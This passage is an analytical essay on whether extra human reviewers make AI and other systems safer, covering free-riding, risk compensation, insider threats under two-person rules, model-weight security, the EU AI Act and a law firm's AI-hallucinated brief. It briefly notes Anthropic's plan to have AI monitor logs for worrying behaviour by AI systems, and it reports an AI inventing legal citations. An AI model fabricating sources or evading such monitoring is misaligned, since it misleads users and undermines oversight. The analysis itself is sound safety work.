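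In interviews about double-checking medicines, hospital staff described people feeling less responsible, deferring to authority and neglecting the second check when time was short. These accounts make it plausible that professionals free-ride, but they do not show how many errors this causes. Watson and Sides write in *Check Mate*, a paper on human checking in high-hazard industries, that people trust two-person checks despite a lack of supporting evidence.

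The 25% loss in the chemical-plant experiments is therefore a poor estimate for any particular profession, but the experiments give better guidance on when to expect a loss. Reviewers are most likely to check less when they have other work to do, can see a trusted colleague's verdict, and answer only for the team's result. Many offices meet all three conditions, so they have little reason to assume that a second reviewer works as hard as the first would alone.

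## Does more review lead organizations to take more risk?

Adding a second reviewer can also change the behavior of people who aren't reviewers. An author may submit rougher drafts, a manager may release more work, and a regulator may permit a system it would otherwise refuse. These would all be forms of risk compensation, the third of Sagan's mechanisms.

### What drivers did with safer cars

Economists have studied risk compensation most closely in driving. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and other devices listed in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules, compared this with the actual number, and found no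 benefit. He concluded that drivers who felt better protected drove less carefully. The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents.

Most later studies found a smaller offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the protection from the devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman has since called his original study "a primitive piece of work" and said that critics now accept that the response exists and dispute only its size (*Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview in Chicago Booth Review).

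Seat-belt laws provide a better test because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the federal safety agency had estimated, and found no significant support for risk compensation. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) added 22 years of data and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. If belted drivers had become more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. Most estimates show no such increase, although a few do.

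Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, suspect that drivers' behavior matters more than this. Crash tests and studies of accident reports suggest that belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole populations find reductions of about 10%. They blame the gap on methods that ignore how drivers behave and leave out everyone who never crashes. But part of the gap arises because a law changes the habits of only some drivers. If a law raised belt use from 50% to 70%, and a belt reduced the wearer's risk of death by 45%, deaths would fall by about 12% even if nobody drove differently.

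The response also varies with the device and the driver. Maheshri and Winston cite earlier work in which riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes. *AI at the Wheel* found that more recent driver-assistance systems reduced a motorist's risk of an accident by 11% to 14% on Texas roads, so any riskier driving did not cancel their whole benefit. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* found that certain safety systems in Israel were associated with more speeding tickets, but only among drivers who also had parking tickets, a sign that they tended to break rules.

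*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safer cars made Formula One drivers more reckless between 1963 and 1973. This seems to have offset the whole safety gain, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers gain far more from speed than commuters do, so in an office that competes on delivery speed, adding reviewers may increase risk-taking more than the seat-belt studies suggest.

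People can respond only to a safeguard they notice. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* observes that better brakes invite people to drive faster, but shatterproof windshields do not. A second reviewer is like the brakes, because authors and managers usually know about the review.

### How strong the effect must be

The psychologist Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory is a stronger claim than Peltzman's. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, summarize it as the view that accident losses depend on the level of risk people aim for, not on how dangerous their surroundings are. According to the theory, if a new safeguard doesn't change that target, people adjust their behavior until they face as much risk per hour as before.

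*Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a published debate between Wilde, Robertson and Pless, includes evidence for the theory from countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Accidents fell at first because drivers were unusually cautious, then rose again once drivers realized that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. This shows that people adjust to the risk they perceive, but not that they always return to the same level of risk.

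Long-run death rates are hard to reconcile with a fixed target level of risk. Maheshri and Winston report that the US automobile death rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, or about 94% in total. If that is a rate per mile, cars would have had to travel about 15 times as fast in 2010 as in 1920 to keep deaths per hour of travel constant. A defender of the theory could reply that people's target fell too. In *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, Adams calls the theory plausible but untestable, because nobody can measure the target.

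The traffic-safety website Science Serving Society uses a feedback scale to describe how changes in behavior affect the benefit of a safety measure. A value of zero means that the measure works as well as expected. At −0.5, changes in behavior cancel half the expected benefit, and at −1 they cancel all of it. An added safeguard makes things worse, as Sagan's argument requires, only if the value is below −1. Most of the seat-belt studies imply a value between zero and −1, while Peltzman's result and Wilde's theory are both close to −1. So even under Wilde's theory, risk compensation alone would not make a second reviewer backfire, and it did not do so in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation either.

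This comparison assumes that people know how much protection they have gained. If they overestimate it, a much weaker response can do harm.

### How much growth cancels a second review

In the running example, a second, independent reviewer with a veto cuts false approvals from 10 to 2 per 1,000 outputs. If each false approval does the same harm, use must grow more than fivefold before total harm exceeds its original level:

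10 ÷ 2 = 5.

If one bad output in ten is invisible to both reviewers, adding the second reviewer reduces false approvals only to 5.6, and growth by a factor of 1.8 cancels the benefit.

| Outputs after adding the second reviewer | False approvals if the reviewers err independently | False approvals if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 1,800 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 6 | about 17 |
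| 5,000 | 10 | about 28 |

Suppose the organization believes the middle column but the last column is true. If it expands to 5,000 outputs, it expects total harm to stay the same, but harm almost triples. If it only triples its output, it may think it is being cautious because it expects false approvals to fall from 10 to 6, but they rise to about 17. The organization can't see this in the reviewers' records, because neither reviewer noticed the errors that got through.

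This can happen even if the organization is not reckless. By expanding to 1,800 outputs, it expects to give up only a fifth of the improvement, ending with 3.6 false approvals instead of 2, but it actually gives up all of it. A response this mild would be hard to detect in a study of seat belts, yet here it cancels the second reviewer's effect on total harm. Free-riding also reduces the growth needed to cancel the benefit. If each reviewer catches only 60% of errors, so that two reviewers let through 8 bad outputs per 1,000, growth of 25% is enough.

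The effects of different people's responses to added review also multiply. In the shared blind spot case, suppose a manager releases 40% more work and authors become more careless, raising the share of bad drafts from 5% to 7%. Either change alone would result in about 7.8 false approvals, still fewer than with one reviewer, but both together would result in about 10.9.

### Authors who check less

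An author who knows that two people will read a draft has less reason to reread it. For an AI-written output, the author is the person who prompted the system and submitted the result. If the number of outputs stays at 1,000, a rise in the share of bad drafts from 5% to 25% would cancel the benefit of an independent second reviewer. If the reviewers share the blind spot, a rise to only 9% would cancel it.

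These figures are based on the assumption that careless authors add every kind of error in the same proportions. If they add only errors that reviewers can see, such as typing mistakes and broken links, two reviewers catch nearly all of them. Visible errors would have to rise from 45 to about 405 per 1,000 outputs before as many bad outputs escaped as with one reviewer. But if authors stop catching the errors that only they could have noticed, fewer than five extra errors per 1,000 outputs would have the same effect. For instance, a programmer may know that a customer's old records use a different date format, which a reviewer couldn't learn from the code.

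Recent evidence comes mainly from open-source software, where contributors submit changes, called pull requests, for a project's maintainers to review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Respondents did not automatically reject such work, but they wanted a clear reason for the change, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these were missing, reviewers had to do work the author had skipped.

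Rahman and colleagues summarize other studies with similar findings. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. Another study, which tracked 294 repositories, found growing pressure from the number of contributions. Many AI-generated pull requests received no review, so some of the extra work may get less checking, whatever a project's rules require.

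This evidence shows that AI tools can shift work from authors to reviewers, but it does not show that authors check less because someone has added a reviewer. Open-source projects reviewed contributions long before these tools existed, and the obvious change is that writing code now takes less effort. A direct test would compare the same authors' drafts before and after a project adds a human review, which none of these studies does.

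Some authors may take more care when they expect someone to review their work, as the first inspectors in Cymek's blurry-image experiment may have done. Software projects are also trying to keep authors responsible. According to Rahman and colleagues, researchers found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

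### Managers who release more

A second review makes expansion tempting, but first it makes expansion harder by adding reviewing work. In the running example, two reviewers carry out about 1,912 reviews for every 1,000 outputs. With no extra reviewing time, an office that used to process 1,000 outputs could process only about 520. Expanding to 5,000 would take almost ten times the original number of reviews. A manager who wants to grow that much must hire many more reviewers or accept hurried reviews that no longer catch 80% of errors.

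Managers can also respond by using AI for riskier work without increasing the number of outputs. The table shows how harmful a false approval can be before the system does more harm than good, assuming that each good output is worth the same amount and ignoring the cost of reviewing.

| Review | Good outputs released per 1,000 | Bad outputs released per 1,000 | Worth using if a false approval costs less than |
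|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | about 902 | 10 | 90 good outputs |
| Two independent reviewers | about 857 | 2 | 429 good outputs |
| Two reviewers with the shared blind spot | about 857 | 5.6 | 154 good outputs |

Taking more risk can be sensible. If a false approval does as much harm as 120 good outputs do good, the office should not use the system with one reviewer but should use it with two, even if both share the blind spot. False approvals then rise from zero to 5.6 per 1,000 outputs, but the benefit of the good outputs outweighs the harm. A rise in total errors therefore does not by itself show that adding the second reviewer was a mistake.

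Assuming that reviewers err independently is dangerous when one false approval cancels the value of between 154 and 429 good outputs. At 300, for example, a manager who makes this assumption expects a net gain worth about 257 good outputs per 1,000. If the reviewers share the blind spot, the office instead loses the equivalent of about 810 and would have done better not to do the work.

The case for expansion also depends on who bears the harm from errors. In Peltzman's account, drivers benefited from going faster while pedestrians bore part of the harm. Similarly, releasing twice as many AI-written benefit decisions may save a company money and be a rational choice for it, even when the harm to applicants who wrongly lose benefits exceeds the company's gain.

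There is less evidence about managers than about authors. Many engineers call review the main bottleneck in releasing software, so hiring reviewers may increase output even if nobody becomes more willing to take risks. A survey of code reviewers cannot isolate risk compensation from this effect. Researchers would have to compare similar teams with and without an added human review and record how much work each team released and how risky it was.

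### Regulators who say yes

A regulator often decides whether an organization may use an AI system at all, and it should compare the system's errors with those of whatever would do the job instead. Suppose caseworkers without AI make 4 comparable errors per 1,000 decisions. If the regulator thinks two reviewers would let through 2 bad outputs per 1,000, it should approve the system on these grounds. But if they actually let through 5.6, the approval makes the public worse off, even though two reviewers work better than one.

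Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that oversight rules can do harm because they "provide cover" for algorithms that governments should improve or stop using. Green surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight and concluded that people usually cannot do what the policies ask of them. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

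Green's clearest case is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. The court worried about errors, bias and the defendant's right to due process, but allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the scores if they never change a sentence, and that if they do change sentences, the court's assurance that judges decide independently is much weaker.

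Oversight can also protect the people who chose the system from blame. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive, but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" for a human to review. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief later blamed "sloppy" investigative work. If leaders can pass the blame for errors to reviewers, they have less reason to be careful about which systems they adopt.

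*Loomis* fits risk compensation well because the court made human discretion a condition of using the program. But policy documents and court opinions cannot show how many systems governments would have rejected without such a condition. The evidence on reviewers is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green cites a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Green also mostly discusses policies that assign one person to check an algorithm, which leaves open whether adding a second person makes a court or an agency still more willing to approve it.

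Policymakers still find human review attractive. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States and calls the reasoning behind it "politically reassuring". The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept much of Green's diagnosis and warn that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control". They are more hopeful than Green that organizations can design it well. Their framework gives different people different jobs. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports, a developer might watch for a decline in the system's accuracy over time, and a compliance officer might use patients' reports to order changes. This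 is closer to overlap than duplication, so the reviewers have a better chance of catching different errors. But the framework is a proposal, and Gaube and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight.

Green would instead make agencies justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works, then publish its case and obtain approval through a democratic review. In the running example, the agency would have to find out whether its two reviewers let through 2 or 5.6 bad outputs per 1,000 before anyone relied on the lower figure. The requirement would slow adoption of good systems as well as bad ones, so it makes most sense for decisions in which a false approval seriously harms people who had no say.

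## Does each added reviewer add an insider?

Reviewers need access to an output to judge it, so each one is a potential insider, meaning someone who misuses authorized access or whose access someone else takes over. A reviewer might leak a file out of anger, take a bribe, or have a password stolen.

Suppose that each reviewer has a 1% chance of becoming an insider over some period, independently of the others. The chance that a group of *n* reviewers includes at least one is

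1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of being an insider, the chance that at least one is an insider is 1% for one reviewer, 2% for two, 4.9% for five and 9.6% for ten. Sagan similarly argued that a larger force of nuclear guards is more likely to include someone working with the attackers, and that this person may be able to defeat the whole force.

The 1% figure is only an illustration, because good data on insiders are scarce. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel discussion, Sagan recalled that the debate with Bunn over guards had made them both realize how little good empirical work there was.

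### What an insider can do alone

The danger depends on what the job allows each reviewer to do. The table assumes that honest reviewers always refuse to approve something harmful.

| Power each reviewer holds | Danger | 1 reviewer | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read outputs | Leak | 1% | 2% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Block outputs | Obstruction | 1% | 2% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Approve alone (any-may-approve rule) | Harmful approval | 1% | 2% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
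| Approve only jointly (all-must-approve rule) | Harmful approval | 1% | 0.01% | almost none | almost none |

A single insider can leak an output, block it or, if one approval is enough, approve it, so each added reviewer increases those risks. If every reviewer must approve, insiders can approve an output without anyone else only if all the reviewers are insiders. If two reviewers each have an independent 1% chance of being an insider, the chance that both are is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

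When every reviewer must approve an output, any one of them can leak or block it, but a harmful approval requires all of them. Going from one reviewer to two therefore raises the risks of a leak and of obstruction by 0.99 percentage points each and lowers the risk of a harmful approval by the same amount. On security grounds alone, the second reviewer is worth adding if a harmful approval would do more damage than a leak and an obstruction combined. A third reviewer raises the risks of a leak and of obstruction by another 0.98 points each but lowers the risk of a harmful approval by less than 0.01 points. To justify the third reviewer, a harmful approval would have to do 99 times as much damage as a leak and an obstruction combined.

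The risk from leaks also depends on how the office divides the reading. If ten reviewers split 1,000 confidential outputs equally, the chance that at least one of them is an insider is still 9.6%, but each reviewer sees only 100 outputs. On average, insiders see 10 of the 1,000 outputs, the same as if a single reviewer read everything. If all ten reviewers read everything, the average is about 96.

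### Bunn's reply to Sagan

Bunn agreed that a larger guard force is more likely to include an insider, but argued that it may be better able to cope with one. A small team may not have enough people for a two-person rule, which requires at least two people to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow such a rule, and Bunn reported in 2004 that the forces guarding Russia's nuclear weapons used a three-person rule. Losing a nuclear weapon could plausibly be 99 times as bad as a leak and an obstruction combined, so a third person may well be justified.

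Bunn also compared a force of five guards with a force of 20, each facing three attackers. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, the larger force is much more likely to include one, at 18% compared with 4.9%. But a single traitor would leave the smaller force with four defenders against four opponents, while the larger force would still have 19 against four. The larger force would lose its advantage in numbers only if it had at least nine traitors.

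This reasoning also applies when reviewers decide by majority. With three reviewers, two would have to be insiders to force an approval, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. The reasoning does not apply to leaks, because a reviewer who copies a confidential file does as much damage in a team of 20 as in a team of five.

### Two people with the same reason to fail

Bunn and Sagan later worked together on *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), which collects cases from armies, banks, casinos and other organizations for managers of nuclear sites to learn from.

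One case is the assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. In 1984, after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, Gandhi received death threats, and officials posted extra guards at her residence. The officer in charge later said they had been trying to prevent an attack from outside. On October 31, two of the guards conspired to kill her. One was new to the residence, as Sagan's argument would suggest. The other was a longtime bodyguard and Gandhi's favorite, so the original force already included one of her killers.

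In the second case, a two-person rule failed to stop a robbery. At the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, two managers had to work together to open the vault. In 2004, robbers kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to help and took £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

The figure of one in 10,000 assumes that two people become insiders for unrelated reasons. At the bank, the robbers gave both managers the same reason, so this was a common-mode failure. Better background checks would not have prevented it, because an honest manager might cooperate to save a family.

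Insiders can also recruit each other. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10% of the crimes involved a conspiracy of insiders. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

If an insider could win over a colleague one time in ten, and either member of a pair could recruit the other, the chance that both are insiders would be about 0.21%. That is about 20 times the chance for two independent people, but about a fifth of the risk from one person who can act alone. The database does not show how often such recruitment succeeds, because one person could have committed many of the crimes without help.

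### What happens when the group grows

Bunn expected hurried hiring to weaken background checks, which could also let an insider join the force. Sagan described a similar problem with government secrets in an interview with Stanford News (2017). After a serious leak, officials tend to classify more information, so more people need clearances and agencies often vet them less reliably. In 2014, 5.1 million Americans held security clearances.

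Hurried hiring can matter more than the number of people hired. If an office expands from two reviewers to ten, and each of the eight newcomers has a 3% chance of being an insider instead of the original reviewers' 1%, the chance of having at least one insider rises to 23%, compared with 9.6% if the office had vetted everyone equally well. Under a two-person rule, two newcomers are nine times as likely to both be insiders as two of the original reviewers.

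Adding people can also weaken a two-person rule, even when vetting stays just as good. The one-in-10,000 figure is for one particular pair, but many organizations let any two members of a larger authorized group act together. The table gives the chance that the group contains enough insiders to act, again assuming that each person has a 1% chance of being one.

| People authorized | Any one can act | Any two can act together | Any three can act together |
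|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% | – |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 8% |

With 20 people, a two-person rule is riskier than trusting a single person (1.7% versus 1%). These figures are pessimistic, because two insiders may have different aims and never learn about each other. An organization can also choose the second person at random for each request. The chance that a given pair are both insiders is then one in 10,000 again, regardless of group size.

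### An honest colleague who does not look

A two-person rule also depends on the honest person noticing that something is wrong. With two approvers, there is a 1.98% chance that exactly one is an insider. If the honest one misses 20% of harmful requests, as the reviewers in the running example miss 20% of bad outputs, the chance that an insider gets a harmful request approved is

0.0198 × 0.2 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.41%.

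This is about 40 times the one-in-10,000 figure.

| Approvers, all of whom must agree | Honest colleagues miss nothing | They miss 20% | They miss 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.41% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.12% | 0.75% |

If honest colleagues miss half of the harmful requests, adding a second approver does not reduce the risk from insiders. If they miss more than half, it increases the risk, because an insider could be in either position and would probably succeed. The break-even point is 50% however likely each person is to be an insider. Free-riding could push the miss rate above 50%, since someone who receives dozens of routine requests from trusted colleagues may stop reading them. Insiders also have a reason to make harmful requests look routine, so colleagues may miss more of those requests than ordinary mistakes.

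A larger team may not act on the warning signs when a member starts behaving strangely. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the insiders had behaved in ways that worried supervisors or coworkers before the sabotage, but their organizations ignored the signs. Before a US Army major killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that he had exchanged emails with a suspected terrorist abroad. Neither office was monitoring his later messages, and each thought the other was doing so.

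### What reviewers of AI systems can reach

People who review AI outputs may read users' private conversations, test unreleased models, or see security-sensitive results, such as a description of an unpatched flaw in widely used software. A second reviewer increases the risk of a leak. An office can limit that risk by removing names and other details the reviewer does not need, or by sending only the most doubtful outputs to a second person.

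Most reviewers do not need access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Weights deserve stricter protection than most outputs because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The research organization RAND (2024) used interviews with 32 experts to describe five levels of security for weights. Level 2 protects against common outside attackers but not insiders, while Level 3 is meant to stop both. Level 3 requires more than one person to authorize sensitive access, gives fewer people access, and makes them use software that limits copying. Level 5, which RAND considered unachievable at the time, requires supervision of everyone who enters the place where the weights are kept.

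Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, for example to "the low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Going from 100 authorized people to 20 reduces the calculated risk under a two-person rule from 26% to 1.7%, which gives some support to the first view. But the calculation assumes that everyone with access can take the weights. RAND points out that more restrictive software can let people use a model without being able to copy it, which eases the conflict between security and productivity.

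Anthropic has published more detail about its own rules. Its *Frontier Model Security* recommends a design in which nobody has permanent access to the most critical systems, and employees must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. In the current version of its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic promises to keep these protections or replace them with equally strong ones.

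A developer can require two people to agree without expecting to stop every insider. In May 2025, Anthropic also revised an earlier version of the policy so that this security standard no longer covered "sophisticated insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the definition, which included anyone who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Two-party authorization constrains these people, but the revised standard did not require Anthropic's defenses to stop them.

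The 2026 policy is more ambitious about insiders. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behavior by employees and AI systems. This adds a check without giving another person access, though the AI doing the checking needs access too. For AI that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, the policy recommends that developers make a strong case that even malicious employees with the most access could not use it to help cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone.

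VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI's position in October 2023 that it did not share the weights of its unreleased models with anyone except its partner Microsoft. This rule limits which companies hold the weights, but not how many of their employees can access them.

Research ideas are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Weights are enormous files, but a valuable technique can be passed on in a short conversation, so a thief may need only one knowledgeable employee. The report recommends two-person or team-based access to the most sensitive techniques, starting at level 4. That can stop an employee from opening a file alone, but at least two people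 then know what it contains.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make their main principle compartmentalization, or dividing information so that few people know all of it. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. At level 3, the organization defines formal compartments, lists who may enter each one and monitors what passes between them. A developer that wanted two people to review every sensitive experiment could follow the same principle by assigning a different pair to each compartment, so that no reviewer would see all the experiments.

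## Proposals for several human reviewers of AI outputs

Anthropic's two-person rule controls access to a model's weights, while other organizations want two or more people to check an AI system's outputs. From late 2027, EU law will require two people to verify some facial-recognition matches. Law firms have colleagues check the citations in a brief, and software projects require someone to approve a change before it is merged into the main code. These arrangements differ in who can block an output, what each reviewer sees, whose mistakes are counted, how the workload changes, and who gains access to sensitive material.

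### Two people for every biometric match

The EU's AI Act does not usually specify how many people must oversee a high-risk AI system. Article 14(5) makes an exception for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies someone by comparing a face or another bodily feature with a database. At least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must separately verify and confirm each identification before anyone may act on it.

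The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a passport gate. It also exempts uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law. A government could therefore exempt its police, who are among the most likely users. The rule was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed it to December 2, 2027.

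This is an all-must-approve rule, since either person can block a match. It applies only to acting on an identification, so one person can still reject a match alone. The rule means fewer false accusations but more missed suspects.

Requiring two people to check "separately" does not guarantee that their checks are independent. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, the two people may work for the same organization, one of them may be the operator who ran the search, and it can be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. Article 14(5) does not prevent the second person from seeing the first verdict, or require them to look at anything beyond the images the first person saw. An agency could choose to blind the second check, but blinding made little difference to how many targets pairs found in Cymek's image-search experiments.

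A face search returns the people in the database who look most like the person in the image, so many wrong matches will be hard for anyone to tell apart from that person. Verifiers are therefore likely to make the same errors. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, half of them wrong, and each verifier confirms 20% of the wrong ones. One verifier would confirm 100 wrong matches, and two independent verifiers would both confirm 20. But if one wrong match in ten would fool everybody, and each verifier still confirmed 20% overall, both would confirm about 56.

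A second reviewer could catch lookalikes by checking different evidence. A second officer who looked into the whereabouts of the man jailed in Florence, Kentucky, might have discovered that he had not been at the bank, which comparing the same two pictures again could not have shown. Another part of the Act, Article 26(10), comes closer to requiring this kind of check. When police use AI to search recorded images for a suspect, it forbids them from basing a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output.

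The Act also requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each match, so an agency could trace a wrongful arrest to both of them. This gives each verifier a separate stake in judging the match correctly. But the log shows only that two people confirmed the match, not that they looked carefully. Software can at least block a match from going forward until the second person confirms it, which would prevent a supervisor's check from being skipped, as CaraComp reported happened in New York.

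A second reviewer nearly doubles the verification work and means that another person sees images of people who may have done nothing wrong. An agency that feels safer may also run more searches, as in the earlier examples of risk compensation.

### A law firm's citation checks

On April 9, 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell asked a New York bankruptcy court for emergency relief in the case of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, the firm admitted in a letter to the judge that the motion contained AI "hallucinations" and other errors (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found them.

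The letter describes three safeguards. Lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI tools. Anyone who uses the tools must independently check everything they produce, including every citation. The firm also has general rules for reviewing citations, whether or not AI was involved. On this motion, lawyers did not follow the AI policy, and the citation review then missed both the AI's fabrications and other errors that seem to have been at least partly human.

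So one check did not happen as the firm intended, and the next did not make up for it. The firm did not tell the court how many people had reviewed the motion or what they had compared with the original cases. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, writes of a failed "secondary review process", but that could mean one associate or several people. Without these details, nobody outside the firm can tell whether the reviewers relied on one another, hurried because the motion was urgent, or read carefully and missed the same things.

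The firm corrected 21 paragraphs of the motion and another 21 paragraphs in five related filings. It found no AI-related errors in the related filings and described nearly all the mistakes there as clerical or without substance. Its review had therefore also missed errors that AI did not cause. The equal counts make the motion and the other filings look more alike than they were, though, because a wrong page number and an invented quotation each count as one correction.

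A quick check would also miss some of the AI's errors. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* relays a *New York Times* account that the motion cited seemingly invented passages from real cases. A reviewer who only checks that each case exists would approve all of these. To find them, the reviewer has to open each case and search for the passage, which is easy once but tedious for dozens of citations. As in Ginzburg's model, each member of a team may hope someone else will do this work.

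Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) recommends more duplication, with several people printing everything and going through it line by line, first a junior lawyer and then a more senior one. It also argues that people edit more lightly as AI does more of the drafting, because they come to the text later. Two full checks would probably have caught many of Sullivan & Cromwell's errors, but only if both people opened the cited cases.

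An easier remedy is to show the reviewer the evidence. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that AI systems display the exact passages that support each claim. A second lawyer could then compare a quotation with its source in seconds. The passage must come from the original document, because a model can invent the context as well as the quotation. Kasneci and Kasneci also warn that a real document can lend authority to a conclusion it does not support, so someone still has to read the passage.

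The reviewers who caught the errors worked for another party. They had no reason to trust the motion and, unlike colleagues at the firm, stood to gain from every mistake they found. But they could read it only after the firm filed it. The motion also asked for some relief before the other side was heard, so the court could have acted on the errors before an opponent pointed them out.

Courts can hold lawyers individually responsible, which should discourage free-riding. Andrew Dietderich, the Sullivan & Cromwell partner who wrote the letter, took responsibility for the failure. In the Delaware case, according to Law360, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of the three lawyers and spared the local counsel, who had accepted responsibility despite receiving the brief late. That seems fair, but it also makes signing a brief that arrives too late to check less risky.

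A court sees only the errors that reach it, so it cannot distinguish a lawyer who caught nine invented citations and missed a tenth from one who checked nothing but received only one invented citation from a colleague. To reward careful reviewers, a firm would have to keep its own record of what each one caught.

It is also hard to tell whether firms with several layers of review do better than lawyers working alone. Mukunda reports that a database of similar incidents grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, and many entries involved small firms or people representing themselves. Those numbers may reflect how many of them use AI, and how often someone notices their errors, as much as how well they check. Adding a reviewer within a firm also exposes a client's secrets to one more person, though lawyers already have a duty to keep those secrets.

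### Approving AI-written code

A software project on GitHub can automatically block changes to its main code until one or more people approve them. AI agents make it less obvious who counts as a reviewer, because a developer who asks an agent for a change has not written the code and might seem qualified to approve it. When GitHub released its Copilot coding agent in 2025, it did not let developers approve changes they had requested from the agent.

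If a rule requires one approval, an AI-written change involves two people, the requester and the approver, but perhaps only the approver has read it. If the requester could also approve, the change might go out without any independent review. Requiring two approvals adds a second person who did not request the change, but that person may also assume that the first approver read it.

In practice, people do not always review independently. One study that Rahman and colleagues summarize found that when AI-written changes are reviewed at all, automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing. The people involved often steer the agent instead of judging its work separately. Someone who tells an agent what to fix and then approves the fix is closer to a coauthor than a second reviewer.

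Reviewers also depend on what the author gives them. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a change's correctness from its "reviewability", meaning whether it comes with enough explanation, evidence and human accountability for a reviewer to use their time well. A correct change can be hard to review if nobody explains why it is needed. If each reviewer takes 20 minutes to work out a missing explanation, adding a second approver raises the total to 40 minutes for something the author might have written in five.

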